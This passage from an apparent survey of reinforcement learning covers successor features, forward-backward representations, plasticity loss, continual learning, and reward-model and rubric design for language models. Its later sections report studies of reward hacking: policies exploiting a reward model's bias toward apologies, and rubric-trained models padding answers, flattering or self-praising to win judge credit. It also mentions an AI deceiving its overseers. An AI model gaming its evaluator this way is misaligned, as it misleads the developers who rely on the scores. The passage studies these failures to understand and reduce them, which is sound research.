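Suppose two features describe three states as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a new task pays 1 in the third state and nothing in the others. Any weighted sum gives the third state the first two states' rewards added together, so no weights can produce 0, 0 and 1. The usual compromise is a *least-squares* fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. With weights a and b, that sum is

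a² + b² + (a + b − 1)²

It is smallest when a and b are both 1/3, so the estimated rewards are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

These estimates correctly rank the third state highest, but they can still mislead the agent. Suppose the agent can either go to the third state, where the run ends, or pass through the first state, the second and the first again before the run ends. Without discounting, the estimated return is 1 for the longer route and 2/3 for the third state. The agent therefore takes the longer route and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1 by going to the third state.

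More experience would not help, because the agent may already have exact values for ψ and all three rewards. A third feature marking the third state would solve the problem, but the agent would then have to learn ψ for that feature. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express. Any such guarantee must allow for errors in the fitted reward, which can add up along a route. In the example, an error of 1/3 per step becomes an error of 1 after three steps.

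### One representation for every reward

*Forward–backward representations* (FB) are an attempt to learn features that will serve any reward, before anyone has chosen one. A program trains two networks on records of an environment that contain no rewards. The backward network, B, describes each possible future state and action with a list of d numbers. The forward network, F, gives another list of d numbers for taking an action now and then following a given policy. Training adjusts the two so that F·B matches how likely the agent is to reach that future state and action, relative to how common they are in the data. When a designer supplies a reward r, the program computes

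z = the average of B × r over the data

The estimated value of an action is F·z, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. B roughly corresponds to the features, F to the successor features, and z to the weights. F also takes z as an input, because each z defines its own policy.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states and four actions, d must be at least 400, and with continuous states no finite d is large enough. For any smaller d, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values of the best policy.

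Suppose B gives the three states above the same two features as before, and each state is equally common in the data. A reward of 1 in the first two states and −1 in the third makes z equal to (0, 0), so the agent estimates every value as 0, as it would if there were no reward. Multiplying the reward by a million multiplies the error by a million. This proves that any short list of features will fail for some rewards, but not that designers are likely to choose those rewards.

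Forward–backward learning is also difficult to train. A critic for a fixed policy normally converges because each full round of updates shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. In forward–backward learning, F both determines the policy and predicts its results, so every change to F changes the target it is trained toward. Zheng and colleagues proved that the shrinking property then fails, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply, though training could still converge. On a problem with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answers, the predictions of future states still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

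They propose a simpler method, *one-step FB*, which learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data. On the same small problem, its errors fell to a ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps. But its target is easier, because its values are those of an agent that takes one better action and then returns to the old policy. It may therefore miss plans that need several rounds of improvement.

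Zheng and colleagues then compared the methods in ten simulated control domains, without training on the new rewards. One-step FB beat the original in eight of them. On a four-legged robot, it scored 645 to the original's 246. On a two-legged walker, it scored 379 to the original's 400, while a different method scored 619. Their summary gives the average gain as 24%, but the text beside the detailed results gives it as 1.4 times the original's score. One-step FB was the best method, or within 5% of the best, in five of the ten domains.

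### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent could avoid relying on a fixed list of features by learning new ones throughout its life. Neural networks learn features in their hidden units, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained with standard methods gradually lose this ability and do badly at learning new tasks. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network does badly on tasks it has already learned.

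In one experiment, a network learned a sequence of thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two new kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training and 200 test pictures, and later tasks were no harder than early ones. The network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was at best slightly better than a linear network, which cannot learn nonlinear features.

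The team then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated ant-like robot to run. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant ran well until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Even in an unchanging environment, an agent's data change whenever its behaviour does. Most of the network's units had become *dormant*, meaning they hardly responded to any input.

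Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a few little-used units during training. The program keeps a running average, for each unit, of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally resets the unit with the lowest average, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset unit does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates. The method preserved plasticity in the picture tasks and, combined with a small penalty on large weights, largely preserved it for the ant.

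Full resets can themselves cause instability. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) pull each unit only part of the way towards new random weights, and pull more useful units less. They trained simulated ants for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. Their method was the only one with no collapse in any of its 15 runs, counting a collapse as a drop in return of at least 8,000 that lasted 4 million steps. With a threshold of 10,000, two methods with full resets had no collapses either, but an agent whose return never rose very high could not fall that far.

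*FIRE* (2026) also reports results that match or beat full resets on three Atari games and on robot control. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), resets helped more as the agent's observations became noisier, but improved final performance on only two of three tasks.

Researchers still don't know what causes loss of plasticity, as *AltNet* (2025) acknowledges. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that in PPO this loss depends strongly on how random the agent's actions are. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that sudden task changes are an artificial test, and shows that networks can keep their plasticity when the world changes gradually.

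Sudden changes in the training data can't fully explain why networks lose their ability to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) at a time. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, eventually learned it more slowly. So did the three smallest models when they trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages. Larger models took longer to decline, but using a formula they estimate that doubling the number of parameters makes the decline take only about 1.8 times as long to appear. Neither large weights nor dormant units tracked the decline in every model.

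### Learning that does not end

Plasticity matters only if an agent is supposed to keep learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, links the assumption that learning can end to the Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that never needs to change. For example, a program learning Go can stop once it has mastered the game. The paper's alternative is adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without ever reaching a solution.

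Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) had already formalized this idea in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a *basis*, a set of agents such as all the policies a particular neural network can represent. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. It stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member forever. A problem counts as *continual reinforcement learning* if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

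In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. The version has a one in 1,000 chance of changing at each step, and the agent sees only its position. One Q-learning agent used a constant step size, while another gradually reduced its step size to zero. The first earned a higher average reward, which they call unsurprising. If the agent could also see which version it was in, one fixed policy would be best. Whether a problem requires endless learning can therefore depend on the representation.

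Whether an agent counts as having stopped learning also depends on the basis. A complete Q-learning program is itself a fixed rule that turns histories into actions, so it counts as having stopped if the basis includes it. Abel and colleagues accept this, but reply that memory and computing power limit the choice of basis in practice. Their definition assumes a single scalar reward and requires the agent's behaviour to keep changing.

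### Measuring an agent that keeps learning

Suppose a city uses one street plan for 100 days, a second plan for the next 100, and then the first plan again. Robot X delivers nothing for the 20 days it takes to learn each plan, then makes ten deliveries a day. It forgets the old plan whenever it learns a new one. Robot Y never learns and makes seven deliveries a day under either plan. Robot Z delivers nothing for the 50 days it takes to learn a plan, then makes ten deliveries a day, and it never forgets a plan.

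| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per day at the end | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Total deliveries in 300 days | 2,400 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Days to recover after the first change | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Deliveries per day when the first plan returns | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The final score doesn't distinguish X from Z. Z comes last on lifetime reward and speed of recovery but first on retention. If the plans kept alternating, Z would catch up with X after 500 days and then stay ahead, so the ranking by lifetime reward also depends on how long the lifetime is.

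*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) describes three common measures. The first is the average height of the learning curve during training on a task. *Forward transfer* compares this curve with that of an agent that starts from scratch. *Forgetting* is the drop in performance on a task between the end of its training and the end of the whole sequence. By that last measure, X forgets nothing about the first plan, because X has relearned the plan by day 300. *ACCRUE* (2026) adds a measure that averages the loss over every later stage, and by this measure X loses five deliveries a day. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) raises a similar problem, since comparing performance only at the ends of training periods misses any forgetting in between. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also counts memory and computing use, which would matter for Z if the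 city had thousands of plans.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. McCutcheon and colleagues compared seven methods on a sequence of robot tasks. Continual backpropagation ranked second on average return during training (0.204) but last on final return (0.100). Adam, a standard optimiser with no resets, ranked last on average return (0.147) but second on final return (0.167).

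Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected return as a measure because an agent in the real world has only one lifetime, so nobody can average over several. They keep the scalar reward and the five axioms behind it, but propose to judge the agent by *deviation regret*. At each moment, the evaluator estimates how much more reward the agent would earn over the next stretch, starting from the situation it has actually reached, if it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always following one fixed policy. The regret is the average of these differences. If an agent adapts well, its regret approaches zero for every change on a chosen list.

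They concede that this measure does not rank agents, because each agent's actions lead it into different situations. For example, a robot that drives into a canal on its first day will have almost no regret in the long run, since no policy can earn any reward from there.

### Search without a fixed objective

Hamidi and Deacon point out that *Three Dogmas* recommends adaptation without defining it, and they take a definition from evolution. In their view, two processes drive adaptation. One improves performance on a known objective, as reinforcement learning does. The other produces variety without any objective, as when evolution creates new ways of life. Organisms also change their surroundings, and so change what it takes to survive. Under selection, anything that meets a *minimal criterion*, such as living long enough to reproduce, can continue, even if it isn't the best solution.

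*Quality-diversity* algorithms run both engines. For delivery robots, one might randomly change stored policies, discard any that let the battery run flat, and keep the best remaining policy for each combination of speed and load. It would keep a slow policy for heavy loads even if a fast one earned more reward, and the slow policy might become useful if the city later banned fast vehicles. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this second engine prepares living things for changes that nobody could have listed in advance, which a Markov decision process leaves out.

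Someone still has to choose the minimal criterion for this kind of search and the features that make two policies count as different. A program that records only speed and load may discard its quiet policies, leaving it as unprepared for a later noise limit as an agent with a fixed list of objectives. Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that this sort of evolution happens in the brain within a single lifetime. But in the most concrete model they cite, patterns of neural activity spread according to how well they solve a given problem, so the model is an example of the first engine, not the second.

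Researchers also have no agreed way to measure adaptation. Hadi considers this the least developed part of both *Three Dogmas* and the seminar about it, and asks what an agent should adapt to, over what timescale, and whether its behaviour or its internal representations should change. At the seminar, David Abel offered four possible views of what it means to learn: to use a special mechanism such as gradient descent, to change behaviour meaningfully due to experience, to reduce uncertainty, or to improve at a task. Hadi suggested another, that an adapted system reflects the statistics of its environment. For example, the visual cortex has more neurons for vertical and horizontal lines, which are also more common in natural scenes. Another participant, Eli Sennesh, objected that this becomes a tautology over evolutionary time. He gave the example of fish, which aren't found out of water because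 they would die there.

Abel's four views of learning can classify the same case differently. While Dohare and colleagues' ant was getting worse at running, its network was still computing gradients and its behaviour was changing with experience, so it was learning according to the first two views. Its score was falling, however, so the fourth view would not count this as learning.

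## How evaluators of language models are learned and combined

Nobody has a formula that separates good answers from bad ones, so developers often train a language model to score well on a learned reward model. The language model is the policy, each answer is an action, and the reward model's score is the reward.

### Fitting one score to comparisons

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. The *Bradley–Terry formula* turns the gap between two scores into the probability of each choice. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of answers A and B, and exp(x) means e to the power x, then

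P(A beats B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other, and an answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance. For each recorded comparison, training adjusts the network to lower −ln P(winner beats loser), which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

Suppose 60% of judges slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them while A is worth 0. If all the judges pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the formula fits this when

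u(A) − u(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The reward model scores A higher than B, so a policy trained on it learns to write A. But A's average utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking more judges would not help, because each record contains only a winner and a loser.

The strength of judges' preferences affects the data only if judges sometimes make mistakes and make fewer when their preferences are stronger. If each group chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using its own utilities, the first group would pick A 73% of the time and the second would almost never pick it. A would win only 44% of comparisons, and B's fitted score would be about 0.25 higher than A's. The fitted order therefore depends on how judges make mistakes as well as on what they prefer.

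It is also debatable whether one person's 10 can be compared with another person's 1. Someone who rejects such comparisons may be content with a majority verdict, but a fitted reward model does not reliably follow the majority either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when judgements are affected by *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, income or reading of the instructions. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

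Suppose the data also include a poor answer, C, that every judge ranks last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%, so A is still first. Now suppose the judges who favour B falsely report that C is better than A. A's average falls to 60% and B comes first, although 60% of judges still choose A over B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

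The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

If hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across answers, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can guarantee this match in general, even with unlimited comparisons. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences may sometimes be an advantage, since catering to whichever group feels most strongly could be dangerous.

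### Richer evaluators and the final number

One remedy is for the reward model to output a *distribution of scores* for each answer. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context affects the judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

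| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, without risk aversion | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The developer reduces the distribution to a single number by choosing which point on it to use as the reward. All of the improvement came from choosing a pessimistic point. Without that choice, the distribution did worse than the ordinary model. The experiment tested only the scoring and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

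A *multi-attribute* reward model has a separate output for each quality, such as accuracy and helpfulness. To train it, developers need to know which quality each judgement was about, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that preference data often omits this. The outputs are usually combined in a weighted sum just before the policy update. The developer can inspect the separate scores, but the policy learns only from the sum, and no choice of weights makes the trade-offs in a concave region of the Pareto front optimal.

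Another design has a reward model for helpfulness, r, and a separate *cost model* for harm, c. The policy must maximise the average of r while keeping the average of c below a limit. The standard way to train it is to reward each answer with

r − λc

and to adjust the multiplier λ during training. The program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 5 and a cost of 2, while another has a helpfulness of 3 and no cost. At λ = 0.5 their rewards are 4 and 3, and at λ = 2 they are 1 and 3.

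Each update still uses one number, but the limit determines how heavily harm is weighed against help. No fixed scalar reward can express a limit on an average, and letting the multiplier λ change is a way around this. However, λ may not settle, because a small change in it can switch the policy from one extreme to the other, as the inspection bonus did.

A *rubric* divides the evaluation into written criteria. Another language model, the *judge*, decides whether an answer meets each one. If s_k is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

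R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For a medical question, the rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that gives only the correct dose gets 0.5, as does one that gives a wrong dose but meets the other two criteria.

The training algorithm then cannot distinguish these answers. Most recent rubric experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. It applies the result, called the advantage, to every token in the answer. The two medical answers would get the same advantage, and so would every statement in them, whether correct or incorrect.

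*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a wide range of evaluator designs. Constitutional AI applies the same written principles to every prompt, while other methods use a checklist written for each prompt, grade individual reasoning steps, or revise the criteria as the policy improves. Methods can combine the judgements through a weighted sum, a product over steps, a learned rule or a preference between two answers. A preference loses much of the detail in the judgements because it records only which answer won.

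### Alternatives to a fixed sum

Three 2026 experiments changed how the criteria are combined. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sorted the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They rewarded one class at a time, switching classes at each new stage of training. The criteria came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with expert-written rubrics. The team trained on 4,000 of the conversations, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

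| Model size (parameters) | Weighted sum | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Alternating did better at every size, but the gains are small and the paper's standard errors are inconsistent. The order of the classes also affected the results.

Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to variance, arguing that combining the classes narrows the spread of rewards and so weakens the signal. If five classes have equal weights and uncorrelated rewards with the same variance, their average has a fifth of that variance. In a test with 16 answers per prompt, the weighted sum had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences equally would not change the advantages.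 A more likely cause is cancellation, as in the multi-objective agents. An answer that is more accurate but less complete than the others may get no net credit for either difference.

The method still gives each answer a single number, the weighted average within the current class. Alternating between classes changes what that number measures over time, so the experiment is better evidence about changing the signal than about giving the policy several signals at once.

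*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but updates its weights for each group of answers. The program estimates the fraction P of the maximum score that the group already achieves on each criterion, counting the highest-reward answers most. It then multiplies each criterion's original weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. Suppose clarity and obeying a role-play instruction start with equal weights, and P is 0.9 for clarity and 0.5 for role-play. The multipliers are about 0.01 and 0.25, so clarity gets about 4% of the total weight and role-play gets 96%. The program then turns the judge's scores into a single reward by comparing the weighted totals.

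Huang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks. The better version of their method, Focal Reward, raised the three models' average scores from 43.49 to 45.68, from 58.64 to 60.02 and from 66.36 to 68.86, compared with the best fixed-weight method. They report that Focal Reward won on every benchmark for every model, 18 comparisons in all, but this counts the better of its two versions each time.

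Huang and colleagues also tested whether the gain from Focal Reward came from its choice of weights or from updating them during training. On four general benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 48.62 with Focal Reward, about 46.15 with fixed equal weights, and 46.04 with the new weights computed once and then frozen. The gain therefore depended on the weights continuing to change as the model improved.

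*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Its judges give each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of answering "yes" minus that of answering "no". A criterion's *reward gain* is its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. Suppose meeting "written in French" adds 20 to the total score, while meeting "clear argument" or "suits the reader" adds 5 each. An answer that meets only the first criterion then outscores one that meets only the other two, 20 to 10.

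To correct for unequal gains, Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

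Their alternative clips extreme scores. It divides all the scores for a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the interval between the medians to the nearer median. If the interval allows a difference of at most 8, the French answer gets 8 and the other still gets 10, so the order is correct. With the same judge, clipping raised the two shares to 77.22% and 16.11%. But on a separate test set with a stronger judge and equal weights, it scored 81.00%, compared with 81.57% for the raw scores.

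Fan and colleagues also used the clipped scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On a writing benchmark, the model scored 43.32 before training, 45.83 after training on raw scores, and 52.24 after training on clipped scores. The last two figures are averages over three seeds. This is good evidence that how the scores are summed affects learning. But Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by how many criteria an answer meets, so their results show how to recover that count from noisy scores, not whether it is the right way to compare answers.

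### Learning from written feedback

A program that crashes usually produces an error message, and a pass-or-fail reward discards it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message as a training signal. Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer to the prompt.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as "division by zero" and a line number.
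3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. It does not write a new one.
4. The training program moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

In effect, each possible token gets its own advantage, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the model wrote a function that counts up to and including n, and the feedback is that it should leave out n. If the faulty "+ 1" had a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.2 after it, its advantage is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Tokens elsewhere in the function keep nearly the same probabilities, so their advantages are close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage.

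Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and, unlike GRPO, assigns credit token by token. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. A single number was therefore more useful when the model computed it from feedback than when it came only from the tests' verdict.

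Besides error messages, the feedback included a successful solution if the model had found one in another attempt at the same problem. The program added this solution to the prompt. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the environment's output alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone therefore achieved much less than the headline result. The tests still determined which solutions counted as successful and measured the final accuracy.

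SDPO requires a model that can make use of criticism. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its advantage generally grew with model size. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also notes that SDPO's teacher is not trained to interpret feedback and relies on what the model can already do.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model writes an answer, receives feedback and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the revised answer more likely on the first attempt, so the model can do without feedback later. SDPO avoids generating a second answer by re-evaluating the first.

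### Optimising against a frozen evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far developers can optimise a policy against a frozen reward model, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, an effect researchers call *over-optimisation*.

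The usual measure of optimisation is K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. In *best-of-N* sampling, a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. K is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward initially grows with the square root of K. They did not find a clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the results.

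Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Let σ be the standard deviation of true reward between answers, M the number of comparisons, and p the probability that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is 6.4, so the limit stays at 3.6 standard deviations when K exceeds 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2. The limit applies to any way of fitting the reward model, but the proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and that developers choose the comparisons in advance.

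Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and the simpler ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two, but √(ln M) fit the larger proxies better. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and a trained policy could produce kinds of answer that were never in the sample.

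*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a policy exploiting a frozen reward model. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy learned to exploit this pattern and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

Rubrics have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) traced it to two sources. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge providing the reward. A panel of three models more capable than the judges checked the judges' decisions.

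Early in training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. Later in training, it rejected 65%. In science, this share rose from 63% to 75%. The weak judge often gave credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. With the strong judge, the shares stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

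The other source was the rubric. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

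About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only about 9% depended on avoiding faults. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation, since they did not train on a rubric with a different balance. They also trained each configuration only once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as other common ways policies exploit rubric judges.

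### Updating the evaluator during training

Retraining the evaluator may remove a weakness that the policy exploits. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy and the reward model together on mathematics problems. At each step, a rule-based program finds a correct answer among the policy's attempts. Another language model changes it into an incorrect one, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. Training collapsed near step 120 with a frozen reward model, but not with the updated one. The paper reports a 0.54% gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

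The updates worked because they added reliable information from outside the reward model. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the rule-based program accepted were correct, although it recognised only 63% of all correct answers. Hong and colleagues could therefore trust the answers it accepted and use the reward model for those in unusual formats. No such program exists for judging whether advice is kind or an essay is persuasive.

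An option that takes less work is to keep the rubric and change which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards were comparable, and each reward was still a weighted average. A trick that satisfied one criterion would no longer earn credit every time.

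Researchers tracked an 8-billion-parameter model with both the training judge and a stronger judge. Without dropout of criteria, the stronger judge's score on a set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

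Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it, and the peaks were similar. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much. Yang and colleagues left the wording of the criteria unchanged, so dropout could not penalize a fault that the original rubric had omitted.

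Rewriting the rubric could add the missing criterion, but Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy develop together, they can form feedback loops, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. If the same judge proposes the new criteria and grades the answers, a fault it cannot recognise may go unnoticed.

SDPO allows a direct comparison of fixed and changing evaluators, because its teacher is a copy of the model being trained. In the first 90 steps, Hübotter and colleagues recorded a best accuracy of 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6% with one that changed slowly and stayed close to its original version. When the teacher changed as fast as the model being trained, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually became unstable.

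## Whether richer evaluators are safer to optimise

A policy can exploit faults in a reward model or rubric, and a more capable policy may find faults that have worse consequences. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single scalar reward increases this danger. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

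Anything a reward omits has a weight of zero. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends only on parcels delivered and collisions, and sounding its horn all day clears the pavement and adds one delivery a month. A robot that maximises this reward will sound the horn all day, however many people it disturbs. A reward can also omit standards of conduct. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, software agents trade the electricity that households generate. If their reward covers only comfort and cost, they may learn to bluff in their bids or manipulate the market.

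### Thresholds, priorities and deferral

Vamplew and colleagues propose giving safety and ethics their own objectives, which the agent does not have to combine in a weighted sum. Suppose the robot can follow a fast policy that makes 60 deliveries a day and causes 12 collisions a year, a moderate one with 50 deliveries and 2 collisions, or a slow one with 30 deliveries and 1 collision. Under a limit of two collisions a year it would choose the moderate policy, and under a strict priority for safety it would choose the slow one.

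A weighted sum can also select the moderate policy. For example, if each collision a year cancels out five daily deliveries, the scores are 0, 40 and 25. But suppose the robot discovers a route that allows 200 deliveries a day with 12 collisions a year. This route scores 140, so the weighted sum selects it, while the limit still rules it out. A limit is therefore safer when a capable agent may find options that the designer didn't foresee when choosing the weights. Neither rule addresses the horn's noise, though, because noise isn't one of the objectives.

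Separate objectives could also help an agent recognise when to ask for help. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could detect its uncertainty about the trade-off and ask a person or shut down safely. They concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways people can't follow, and that separate objectives would not guarantee control over it.

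An experiment with a language model shows how badly an omitted objective can suffer. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports these results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one of its two datasets:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
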